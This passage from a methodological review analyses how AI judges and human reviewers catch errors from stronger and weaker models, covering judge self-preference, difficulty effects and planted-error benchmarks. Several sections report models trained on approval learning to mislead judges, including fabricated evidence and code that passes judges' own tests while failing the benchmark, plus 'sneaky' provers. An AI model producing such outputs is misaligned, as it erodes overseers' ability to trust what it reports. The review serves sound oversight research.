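| All of them | 66% | 53% |
| From eight answers per task, four wrong where possible | 70% | 67% |
| One per task, only tasks that both generators sometimes fail | 70% | 70% |

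After matching, both generators contribute the same number of errors on the same tasks. The fall from 68% to 17% comes from a matched comparison, so differences in which problems the two models failed can't explain it.

Matching narrows the range of problems the result applies to. A generator that fails an easy problem 5% of the time will fail at least once in 64 attempts on 96% of such problems. If it fails one time in a thousand, it will produce a failure on only 6% of them, and the rest drop out. The strongest generator in the grid therefore largely determines which problems remain for all the others, and adding a much stronger one could remove most of them. If sophistication hides errors mainly on hard problems, the matched estimate will overstate its effect on the easy problems that dropped out.

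The matched rate also differs from the rate a user of the strong generator would experience. In the example, the judge catches 70% of the strong generator's errors in the matched comparison but 53% of the errors the generator actually makes, because most of those are on hard tasks. An editor deciding how far to trust the judge needs the 53% figure, while someone investigating why the judge fails needs the matched one.

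Matching also has a less obvious drawback. It keeps nearly all the problems with wrong answer keys, because every generator is marked wrong on them. If 30 of 1,000 problems have wrong keys and all 30 are among the 200 that survive matching, their share rises from 3% to 15%. If a strong generator gave the true answer to all 30 and the judge accepted those answers, measured detection would fall from 68% to 58% with no change in how well the judge catches real errors. Wrong keys could account for some of the fall to 17%, but accounting for all of it would require wrong keys on three-quarters of the matched problems, which is implausible.

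### Difficulty bands with different mixes of generators

The comparison between difficulty levels is not matched in this way, because Zhou and colleagues pool the answers of all 15 generators within each of the four difficulty groups. The wrong answers in the easiest quarter come mostly from weak generators, since strong ones rarely fail there, while those in the hardest quarter include many from both.

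Suppose a judge catches 70% of a weak generator's errors and 30% of a strong one's, at every level of difficulty. On the hardest problems, each generator supplies four wrong answers per problem, and the judge catches 50% of the total. On the easiest problems, the weak generator again supplies four, but the strong one fails once in 200 attempts and supplies an average of about a third of a wrong answer per problem, so the judge catches 67% of the total. Pooled detection is therefore 17 points lower on the hardest problems than on the easiest, even though difficulty has no effect on how well the judge catches either generator's errors.

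Zhou and colleagues found no consistent fall of this kind. The mixing may have been too weak to matter with their 15 generators, or the judges may have become stricter on hard problems and caught more of each generator's errors there. Pooled rates can't distinguish these possibilities, so the flat trend is poor evidence that difficulty has no effect on error detection.

With GPT-4o as the judge, they also report both rates for each generator within narrow bands of difficulty, so difficulty is nearly constant. Among the 181 mathematics problems with average pass rates between 70% and 80%, detection falls sharply as generators get stronger, while correct acceptance rises modestly. The same happens in that band for knowledge and reasoning problems. This supports the matched comparison, though there is only one judge and the strongest generators' errors must come from relatively few of the 181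 problems.

Neither the main text nor the appendices include a model with terms for problem, generator and judge together, though the data would allow one. A model with a separate term for each problem compares generators within problems, as matching does, but it can use any problem that at least two generators sometimes fail. Adding an interaction between generator strength and problem difficulty could also show whether strong generators' errors are especially hard to catch on hard problems.

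The difficulty scale has the weakness, discussed earlier, that it comes from the same models that wrote and judged the answers. As a check, Zhou and colleagues replaced it with a measure that needs no answer key. Qwen2.5-3B answered each problem eight times, and the more its answers varied, the harder the problem counted as being. If *p* is the share of attempts that gave a particular answer, then

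difficulty = −Σ *p* log *p* / log 8,

with the sum taken over the different answers. The value is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if all eight differ. A split of 4, 2, 1 and 1 gives 0.58. The main results for difficulty stayed the same.

The new measure still depends on a model that took part in the study, and it can also misjudge problems that contain a tempting trap. If the model falls into the trap all eight times, the problem scores 0 and counts as one of the easiest. Judges may miss errors on such problems because they make the same mistake themselves.

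The flat trend also depends on the type of judge. Zhou and colleagues repeated the analysis with two judges that reason at length before answering, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in their "thinking" modes. Both caught more errors on easier problems in all three subject areas, and both still caught fewer errors by stronger generators. Since the leading models now reason this way, the finding that difficulty doesn't affect error detection probably doesn't apply to them.

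Size alone didn't change the results. Qwen3-235B, used without extended reasoning on the mathematics problems, showed the same two patterns as the smaller judges. Qwen2.5-72B also showed them with two other sets of instructions, one of which told it to solve the problem before judging.

Judges' accuracy also depends on the number of possible answers. On hard reasoning problems, many judges had a balanced accuracy (the average of the rates at which they accept correct answers and reject wrong ones) below 50%, which is worse than guessing. Zhou and colleagues trace this to judges that accept only answers matching their own. On a three-option question that it never solves, such a judge accepts no correct answers and rejects half of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 25%. The problem didn't arise in mathematics, where answers are open-ended, or on knowledge questions with ten options.

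Another way to study difficulty is to keep the generator fixed. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed public verdicts by eight AI judges on GPQA answers written by Llama-3.1-70B. The judges' acceptance rates correlated with difficulty at 0.54 for correct answers and 0.65 for incorrect ones. Because both rates moved in the same direction, the judges' criterion must have changed from question to question, whether or not *d′* also changed. In a separate data set, an AI judge of software repairs was more lenient on easy issues.

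### Judges that resemble the generator

Generator strength may not explain all of the fall from 68% to 17%, because the judge may be lenient towards outputs that resemble its own. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, belongs to the same family as the strong generator, Qwen3-32B, while the weak generator is a Llama model.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, give grounds for this suspicion. They tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and compared solutions in a grid of 12 models from four families. They converted each solution to a numerical vector and averaged the similarity between two models' vectors over all the problems. Judges accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions were more like their own. This held within families and among the 108 pairings of models from different families.

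Resemblance is confounded with strength. Two strong models write similar solutions partly because both are usually right, so a strong judge will resemble strong generators more than weak ones. A full grid can help to separate the two. If strength hides errors, detection should fall for every judge as generators get stronger, but if resemblance is the cause, it should fall only for judges that are like the strong generators. Zhou and colleagues found that detection fell for nearly all their judges, including those from other families, which suggests that strength is at least part of the explanation. The 51-point drop for one Qwen judge may still overstate the effect of strength.

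Lu and colleagues mostly report a different outcome, verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. It is useful for deciding whether to use a judge but a poor measure of hidden errors, because strong generators leave less room for improvement. Suppose a weak generator is right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and catches 68% of its errors. The gain is 21 points. For a generator that is right 85% of the time, with 98% of its correct answers accepted, the gain would be 10 points if the judge still caught 68% of errors and 2 points if it caught 17%. More than half of the drop from 21 to 2 points would therefore occur even if the judge caught the same share of errors from both generators.

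Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, fitted the kind of joint model that Zhou and colleagues lack. Six small open-weight models answered questions about medical images, and all six then judged every wrong answer without knowing who had written it. That gave 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers to 4,646 questions. The model is

log-odds of acceptance = judge + generator + dataset + own-work effect + question + input + question-by-judge.

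The last three terms are random draws that average zero. The question and generator terms play the roles of *T* and *G* in the judging model. The own-work effect is how much more lenient a judge is when grading its own answer. It has a separate value for each of the six judges, all positive, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. A judge that accepts half of other models' errors on a question would accept about 70% of its own at the lowest ratio and about 90% at the highest.

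On the log-odds scale, the largest own-work effect is 2.1, almost as large as the fall from 68% to 17%, which is 2.3. An effect this large can distort a comparison between strong and weak generators. Researchers who use a strong generator as their only judge could mistake one for the other.

Jin and colleagues use the generator terms as adjustments and don't relate them to ability, so their results don't show whether errors from more capable models pass more often. Even if they did relate them, six models of similar size would provide little evidence. Their statistical model also has no general interaction between question and generator.

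A second experiment tested whether the leniency is specific to errors or extends to all of a model's own work. Each of the six judges assessed 1,200 answers, half of them correct. Judges favoured their own answers in both halves, and the preference was on average 7 percentage points larger for wrong answers. But the size of this difference depends on whether it is measured in percentages or odds. For HuatuoGPT-Vision, one of the six, it was 10 percentage points but almost nothing in odds (a ratio of 0.99). None of the six ratios was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Judges already accept most correct answers, which leaves less room to favour their own. The results are therefore compatible with judges being lenient towards all their own work.

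Some judges also favour the work of certain other models. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports that cheaper models, including Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-OSS-120B, were either too inaccurate at checking mathematical proofs or significantly biased towards certain generators. The project stopped using AI models to judge correctness. Both findings support adding a judge-by-generator term to the judging model, or using judges from model families that wrote none of the answers.

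### Subtler errors or a more lenient judge

Judges in Zhou and colleagues' grid accepted more of the strong generators' wrong answers and slightly more of their correct ones, which is consistent with greater leniency toward strong generators.

Suppose Qwen2.5-72B accepted 90% of the weak generator's correct answers and 98% of the strong one's, which would fit the general pattern. Given the published error detection rates of 68% for the weak generator and 17% for the strong one, *d′* would fall from 1.75 to 1.10 and the criterion from −0.41 to −1.50. Error detection falls by 1.42 on the z scale, and the shift in criterion would account for 1.10 of this and poorer discrimination for 0.32. The strong generator's errors would then seem subtle mostly because Qwen2.5-72B is more willing to accept that generator's answers in general.

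The published rates can't be used for this calculation because the two rates come from different sets of problems. Zhou and colleagues measure correct acceptance on problems that every generator solves at least once, and error detection on problems that every generator fails at least once. Comparing *d′* between generators requires problems that meet both conditions.

The question is easier to study with judges that give scores, because a researcher can change the passing threshold afterwards. Iyengar used published scores from 19 reward models (models trained to rate answers) on solutions to 500 mathematics problems by Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. With one fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's for 16 of the 19 reward models. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With these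 thresholds, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19, about what would be expected by chance. The reward models had given the larger model's answers higher scores whether they were right or wrong.

Comparing two generators from one family holds style fairly constant but covers a limited range of strength. The mix of problems each generator fails could also be hiding an effect. The larger model's errors are mostly on hard problems, so if reward models give lower scores to all answers on hard problems, this would offset any advantage those errors gain from being subtler. Repeating the analysis on problems that both generators sometimes fail would show whether this is happening.

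Software tests provide a contrast because an answer's style and confidence don't affect their results. Iyengar examined programs that 17 models wrote for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and used HumanEval+, a much larger collection of tests, to determine which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across the 17 models, the rank correlation between a model's strength and the share of its wrong programs that the original tests accepted was 0.97.

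Much of that rise could come from stronger generators making fewer crude errors. Suppose 10% of a weak generator's programs pass the original tests and 8.6% pass the larger collection. Then 91.4% of its programs are wrong, and 1.4% are wrong but pass the original tests, so the false-acceptance rate is 1.5%. If the corresponding pass rates for a strong generator are 90% and 85.5%, then 14.5% of its programs are wrong and 4.5% are wrongly accepted, which gives a rate of 31%. The share of all programs that are wrongly accepted has only about tripled, but the share that are wrong has fallen by a factor of about six.

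In this sense the strong generator's errors are harder to catch, since they typically break the program only in unusual cases. But the original tests may also cover too few cases on the problems where strong generators still fail, which would be a property of the task. Iyengar averages false acceptance over tasks, and a strong generator's wrong programs come from fewer tasks than a weak one's. Comparing generators only on tasks where both strong and weak ones fail would show how much of the correlation remains.

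Tests have no threshold to adjust, so the remedy is to write more tests. An AI judge's leniency can be corrected by adjusting its threshold, but only with labelled answers from the new generator. A threshold chosen on an older generator's answers will let through too many errors if the judge gives higher scores to the new generator's style.

### Frontier generators

The models in these grids are small or old by current standards. Hard2Verify, the olympiad benchmark by Pandit and colleagues, has stronger generators but far fewer outputs. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution to each of 80 problems. The researchers dropped garbled solutions and those with only a few long, dense steps, leaving 200 of the 240 and gaps in the grid. One solution per problem is also too few to separate a generator's usual behaviour on that problem from the quirks of a single attempt.

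The three generators also acted as judges. Over all the steps, their rates were:

| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% |

Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's, so its low detection rate on its own errors could be due to leniency towards its own work. But GPT-5, whose acceptance rate for correct steps varied least between generators, also had its lowest detection rate on Gemini's errors. Gemini's leniency can't explain that, so its errors are probably harder to detect.

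The 1,860 graded steps carry less information than the same number of independent steps would. A judge who misses a mistake is likely to miss all the steps that depend on it, which also count as incorrect. The published rates imply that 158 of the 200 solutions contain an error, 68 from Claude and 90 from the two stronger generators together. Margins of error for differences between generators should be based on these counts, not on the 780 incorrect steps.

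A judge can also reject a flawed solution for a bad reason, without finding its flaw. GPT-5 marked at least one step as wrong in 93.7% of the flawed solutions, but when asked for the first incorrect step, it named the right one in 62.7%. Longer solutions give a judge more opportunities to reject for a bad reason, so a fair comparison of generators should count how often the judge locates the error as well as how often it rejects the solution.

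The comparison of writing and self-grading by Pandit and colleagues has a further weakness. How far a model's grading score exceeds its writing score depends heavily on how good a generator it is. If *c* is the share of correct steps, the gap is

(1 − *c*) × (error-detection rate) − *c* × (share of correct steps rejected).

With Claude's overall rates and half its steps correct, roughly its actual share, the gap between verification and solving is 21 points. With GPT-5's overall rates and three-quarters of the steps correct, it is 15 points. GPT-5 catches far more errors, but its gap is smaller because there are fewer errors to catch. The gap therefore can't be used to rank judges or to show that verification gets easier relative to solving as models improve.

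Such grids are small because grading takes so long. Annotators needed 90 minutes on average to grade a solution and 63 to review it. At that rate, it would take about 24,500 hours to grade and review eight solutions from each of 15 generators to the same 80 problems, the scale used by Zhou and colleagues.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tests stronger judges than earlier work did, comparing GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open-weight models on three sets of olympiad proofs. With an ensemble of specialised prompts, one of the smaller judges, Qwen3.5-35B, performed about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each problem comes with several AI-written proofs that people have graded from 0 to 7. Where the records identify the generator of each proof, a researcher could compare how often the same judge misses different generators' errors on the same problem,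 with no new grading.

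## Human judges shown different answers to the same questions

The judges in the crossed studies were AI models or software tests. A human verdict can take several minutes, so a study with human judges is unlikely to collect eight million of them. A smaller study can still isolate the effect of the generator with a paired design, in which two generators answer the same questions and people judge both sets of answers.

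In the judging model, the log-odds that a judge rejects a wrong answer are *J* − *T* − *G* − *I*. If generators 1 and 2 both get a question wrong, subtracting the second generator's log-odds from the first's leaves

(*G*₂ − *G*₁) + (*I*₂ − *I*₁).

The task term *T* is the same for both answers, so it cancels out of the difference between them, and the researcher doesn't need to know how hard the question is. The average difference over many questions is the effect of switching generators on that set of questions. Because *T* cancels, the comparison can't measure the effect of difficulty.

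The judge term *J* drops out only if the two sets of answers go to equally skilled judges. No one should judge both answers to the same question, because working through the first makes the second easier. Researchers therefore assign answers to judges at random and rely on differences between judges to average out.

### Before and after training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used this design to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers build a reward model that predicts people's ratings, then adjust a language model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. If people overlook subtle errors, the training may reward answers that only look right. Wen and colleagues compared small language models, with 7 billion parameters, before and after RLHF.

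In one task, reading comprehension, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Readers without a time limit had already established the right answer. The other task was to write a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the passages would take roughly 15 minutes to read in full, so they could only look things up. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Each judge saw a question only once and didn't know which version of the model had answered it.

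For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on people's verdicts on arguments of this kind and another on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because judges in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
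|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |
| Mistaken verdicts, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Change in share of all answers accepted | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |

The top row uses only questions that both versions got wrong, which removes the composition effect. Since the reading questions had two options, both versions defended the same wrong answer, and only the argument differed. Two wrong programs, however, can contain different bugs, and one bug may be easier to find than the other. Pairing therefore holds the question constant but not necessarily the error. Researchers can hold the error constant too by giving reviewers manuscripts with deliberately inserted errors.

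The false acceptance rates in the top row rest on only about 100 of the 250 questions per dataset. Wen and colleagues chose 200 of the 250 so that both versions were right on half of them and both were wrong on the other half. If each answer received one verdict, the standard error of each rise is about 7 points. The true rise could then plausibly be from 11 to 38 points for reading with the task-specific reward, and from 5 to 32 for programming.

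The other 50 questions came from those that only one version got right. Wen and colleagues reweighted the verdicts to match the full pool of questions when estimating the overall rates in the lower two rows. If such questions made up half the pool, each of the 50 would count as much as four of the others, so a few unusual verdicts on them could noticeably shift the overall rates.

The error rate rose for 71% of the judges in reading with the task-specific reward, 76% in reading with the general reward and 90% in programming, so a few gullible judges can't explain the results. The judges also put no less effort into the second set of answers. The readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540).

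### Poorer discrimination, with no gain in ability

The published figures also help to show whether the judges simply became more lenient. Let *c* be the share of answers that are correct and *A* the correct-acceptance rate. An accepted wrong answer counts both as an acceptance and as a mistaken verdict, so it cancels when one share is subtracted from the other:

share of answers accepted − share of mistaken verdicts = *c* × (2*A* − 1).

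With the task-specific reading reward, acceptances rose by 6.0 points and mistakes by 15.6, so the difference between them fell by 9.6 points. Because the share of correct answers barely changed and was close to half, this means that judges accepted correct answers about 10 points less often than before. With the general reward, they accepted correct answers about 2 points more often, and in programming this rate stayed almost the same.

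These estimates are rough because they depend on the reweighted rates. Still, acceptance of wrong answers rose by 18 to 24 points with no comparable rise for correct ones, so the judges became worse at telling the two apart, and greater leniency can't be the whole explanation.

Some changes in the answers can be measured without the judges' verdicts. After training, the incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but passed every test that its judge wrote. The earlier version's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clearer structure made the mistake easy to find. In the reading task, the earlier version's arguments sometimes supported both options, while the trained model's arguments consistently supported its wrong answer and included more convincing fabricated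 evidence.

RLHF hardly improved the models' accuracy, so the second generator was no more capable than the first. The experiment therefore concerns one kind of output sophistication, features that hide errors, and doesn't show that stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness and had people judge their answers to 160 of the 250 questions. These models gave more correct answers, but false acceptances rose much less than after training on the imperfect rewards. In the reading task, their explanations were often unconvincing, and judges tended to say they were unsure. The choice of reward therefore affected the judges more than the gain in ability did.

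### A training setup that withheld the story

Wen and colleagues presented their results as a side effect of standard training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) and found that the setup was far from standard. In the reading task, the software cut the stories so short during training that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question, according to GPT-4o, which compared the full and shortened stories. The reward models were given the question, the options and the argument, but none of the story.

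When a language model can't find the answer and the reward model can't check it, persuasion is the main way to earn a higher reward. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the language model learned to choose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. That strategy is right about half the time on two-option questions, which fits the flat accuracy in the original experiment.

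They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it fell from about 52% to 50%.

Another run kept the newer model and the reasoning but withheld the text again. Accuracy stayed near chance, which shows how much the missing text mattered for learning to answer correctly. But the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, did not recur. Chandna and colleagues attribute that pattern entirely to the missing text, but the text was still missing in this run, so the newer model or the changed prompt must have played a part.

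There was no repaired experiment for programming, where the problem is milder. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (word fragments). The limit may have encouraged dense code, which could help explain why the programs became harder to read.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original authors replied that they cut text and limited the reward model's information deliberately, because human evaluation has similar limits in practice. The first author added that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other ways to check an argument and that the original paper never mentions these restrictions. The defence also fits the experiment's own judges poorly, because even a reader with three minutes can search the passage for a quotation, while the reward model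 had no passage.

Despite the dispute, the finding that people judged the second set of answers less accurately still stands. It depends on the human verdicts and the known correct answers. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and the flaws they found in the training don't change what the judges were given to read. However, many of the reading answers came from a model that had to guess and invent support for its guess. A capable model that has read the whole text may make quite different errors.

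The original experiment is now weak evidence on whether ordinary RLHF produces such answers. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in normal training.

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had three AI raters judge answers from published versions of Tulu 3.1, an open-weight model, at successive stages of training. The raters saw each answer first without and then with the model's explanation. When they had failed to reject a wrong answer to a school arithmetic problem without the explanation, they rejected it with the explanation 71.7% of the time if the model had only learned to imitate example answers, and 60.2% of the time if it had also trained on preferences between answers. This is consistent with preference training making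 errors more convincing, but the raters were AI models and the two versions didn't necessarily fail on the same problems.

### Two ways of making a model better at arithmetic

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) kept the pool of problems the same and varied the training objective. They trained one model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family only to answer school arithmetic problems correctly. They trained another against a much smaller model, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded the larger model in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier rated the same way.

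Seventy-five people then judged solutions from the starting model, from two stages of the correctness-only training and from successive rounds of the helpful model. They had 45 seconds per solution and saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. Kirchner and colleagues excluded four judges who did no better than chance, which left 15,983 verdicts.

Correctness-only training made the model much better at arithmetic, but people judged its solutions less accurately and more slowly. The helpful model also improved substantially, though less, and by the end of training people judged its solutions as accurately as the starting model's. Greater ability therefore doesn't always make solutions harder to judge. The study identifies how the training objective affects people's accuracy under time pressure, and the direction of the effect depends on the objective.

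Kirchner and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so their results don't show whether people caught fewer errors, accepted fewer correct solutions, or both. The scoring method makes this harder to determine, because they asked people whether the whole solution was correct but judged each verdict only by the final answer. Late in training that rewarded only correctness, the model often reached the right answer through largely unintelligible text, so someone who rejected that text as a bad solution would be marked wrong.

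Differences in which problems were included may also have had a small effect. The researchers needed both a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem, so they dropped problems for which 128 attempts produced only one kind. If they applied this rule to each version separately, stronger versions would lose more of the easy problems, and people would judge those versions' solutions on a harder set.

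The study partly crosses difficulty with generator. Kirchner and colleagues split each version's solutions into four groups by how often that version solved the problem. Correctness-only training reduced human accuracy most on problems the model couldn't solve reliably. This looks like an interaction in which the less readable style does more harm on hard problems. But difficulty was measured separately for each version, so the hardest quarter for the starting model may contain different problems from the hardest quarter for the trained one. A separate panel of solvers could put all the problems on one scale, and the existing verdicts could then be regrouped by that scale.

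Kirchner and colleagues also found that people judged the sneaky model's solutions less accurately over successive rounds, but this result comes from a pilot study that they call potentially flawed. Ten judges saw the rounds in order over about a month, so they had more experience by the later rounds. The decline would overstate how much better the errors were hidden if the judges got tired, and understate it if they improved with practice. The main experiment avoided this problem through random assignment.

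### Studies that vary something else

The human supervision study in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), whose lead author is also called Zhou, varied task difficulty. In AlphaGalileo's press release about the paper, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, co-author Wout Schellaert says that people fail to recognise wrong results at different levels of difficulty. This design can identify the effect of difficulty on error detection when the same generator supplies the wrong answers at every level.

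People's confidence in their own judgment is a poor substitute for such a test. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025) reports that 86.4% of participants felt able to verify the solution to a simple problem and 68.2% the solution to a difficult one. A well-written wrong answer could raise a judge's confidence while lowering their accuracy.

Other studies hold the answer fixed and vary how it is presented. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) asks people to locate the faulty step in solutions to school arithmetic problems, and compares ways of displaying the reasoning, such as highlighted text, a diagram or lines of pseudo-code. This design can identify the effect of the display.

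Zhu, Truong and colleagues varied whether people saw an explanation. Nineteen students judged answers to 40 competition mathematics problems, and each student saw eight answers alone and eight with the model's reasoning. They were right 83.6% of the time without the reasoning and 80.9% with it. With 152 verdicts in each condition, the standard error of that difference is more than 4 percentage points, so the result doesn't show whether explanations helped or hurt. All the problems came from two neighbouring levels of difficulty, and the researchers compared weak and strong models using only AI raters.

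In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators rated four chatbots in three rounds. The researchers concluded that evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. Within each round, all the chatbots answered the same prompts, so they can be compared fairly. But between rounds, the prompts changed from real events to everyday problems and then to questions about things that didn't exist, while the rating form changed from detailed scales to a yes-or-no report of errors. The evaluators may have judged differently because of the prompts, the form or their growing experience, and the design can't separate these effects.

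In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty separately and had AI judges assess answers from weak and strong generators at each difficulty level. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that did the same with human judges. Zhu, Truong and colleagues list a related experiment as future work, a larger human study of how an explanation's content and the model's capability jointly affect people's ability to judge answers.

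## Planting known errors in finished work

A strong generator may make too few mistakes for researchers to study how well judges catch them. Researchers can instead plant an error in a finished piece of work that they believe to be sound, called the host document. They then know where the error is and why it is wrong without relying on any judge, and they can choose which kind of error goes into which document.

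Medical journals planted errors in papers to test human reviewers long before language models existed. In a 2008 trial, Sara Schroter and colleagues sent BMJ reviewers three papers with nine major errors planted in each, and the reviewers found about three of the nine on average. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) note in *FLAWS* that controlled studies have shown that experts can miss major errors and still recommend acceptance. When all the reviewers read the same papers with the same errors, a trial can compare them fairly and show which errors they tend to miss. But the trial can't test whether abler authors make errors that are harder to catch, because the author doesn't vary.

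In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, mainly to train CriticGPT, a model that reviews code. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

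The same study used a second set of bugs, which human raters had already pointed out in ChatGPT's code. The planted bugs were harder for people to catch and more severe on average. Part of the difference in difficulty probably comes from how each set was chosen. Suppose half of all bugs are easy and half are hard, and any checker has an 80% chance of catching an easy bug and a 20% chance of catching a hard one. A checker then catches 50% of all bugs. But of the bugs that one person has already caught, four in five are easy, so a second checker catches 68% of that group.

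The planted bugs were selected in the opposite way. The programmers had to confirm that a language model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, though McAleese and colleagues didn't strictly enforce this. In the example, an easy bug meets this requirement 49% of the time and a hard one 99% of the time, so a checker catches only 40% of the bugs that meet it. The catch rates for the two sets differ by 28 points even though every bug came from the same pool.

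### From host document to scored finding

The host paper should be sound, because a judge who reports a real flaw but misses the planted one counts as having failed. Xi and colleagues therefore used papers accepted by ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The host paper should also be recent, since a model that saw the original during training might notice the change from memory. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used preprints posted after the knowledge cut-off of every model in the study. The two aims conflict, because the newest preprints have often not been peer reviewed.

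A language model now usually writes the planted error. Zubeldia and colleagues gave a model the source text of a paper and a description of the error they wanted, and asked for a single edit. Software accepted the edit if the passage it replaced occurred exactly once in the source, the replacement changed that passage, the citation markers stayed the same and the document still compiled. Planting 177 errors in astrophysics papers this way cost 87 cents.

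None of those checks shows that the edited statement is false. One of the "subtle" citation errors deletes the word "Schechter-like" from a description of a model taken from another paper. The shorter description is vaguer but still true, so a judge who lets it pass has hardly made a mistake.

Experts therefore need to audit at least a sample of the planted errors. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, examined 40 of theirs and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors. Xi and colleagues checked errors that two models had planted in the same 59 papers, and accepted 57 of GPT-5's and 53 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Invalid errors lower the measured detection rate. If a fifth of the edits are harmless, a judge who rightly ignores them and catches 90% of the real errors will score only 72%.

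Planting an error can also leave signs of editing. McAleese and colleagues trained models to recognise code that had been tampered with. Small models struggled, but performance improved steadily with size. A strong judge might therefore catch some planted errors by noticing signs of editing, which wouldn't help it find natural errors.

Planted errors can leave logical traces as well as stylistic ones. In one astrophysics paper, the planted error changes the sample in the body from about 290,000 galaxies to 29,000, but the abstract still gives 290,000. A judge who knows no astronomy can find the error by comparing the two passages. A generator that made this mistake on its own might well have used the wrong number throughout. Xi and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the model that inserts the error change several passages to keep the paper coherent.

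Finally, somebody has to decide whether a judge's complaint matches the planted error. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, three models from different companies compared each review with the record of planted errors, and the majority decided. Another model call, with access to the whole paper, settled uncertain cases. One researcher checked 132 of these decisions for a single paper without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the panel had counted a detection that the researcher rejected, so the published rates may be a few percentage points too high. The panel models did not favour reviewers built on their own company's models.

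### Three severities in the same paper

Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. There were four types of error: misrepresented citations, inconsistent numbers, faulty mathematics, and general issues such as a contradiction between methods and results. Each type came in three severities. Among the numerical errors, a subtle one changes the top of a range from 0.34 to 0.35 in the abstract only, a clear one changes −1.5 to −5.1, and a blatant one divides a whole into parts of 40% and 75%.

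Every paper had a clean copy and three altered copies. Each altered copy contained one error of each type, and each combination of type and severity appeared exactly once across the three copies. This made 12 errors per paper, except for one astrophysics paper that had too few equations for the three mathematical errors.

This arrangement separates the effect of severity from the effect of the host paper, because an obscure paper contributes equally to the results for all three severities. The precaution seems worthwhile because different AI reviewers tended to do badly on the same astrophysics papers, with detection rates that correlated at 0.39 on average across papers.

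The table shows how often reviewers caught each kind of error, averaged over the nine or ten systems that caught more than a handful.

| Error type | Field | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Astrophysics | 8.7% | 13.1% | 24.3% |
| Citations | Machine learning | 21.5% | 31.1% | 51.9% |
| Numbers | Astrophysics | 53.6% | 58.7% | 72.0% |
| Numbers | Machine learning | 57.0% | 69.6% | 71.1% |
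| Mathematics | Astrophysics | 47.3% | 40.4% | 59.3% |
| Mathematics | Machine learning | 54.8% | 58.5% | 64.4% |
| General issues | Astrophysics | 53.5% | 41.0% | 69.3% |
| General issues | Machine learning | 71.1% | 45.2% | 80.7% |

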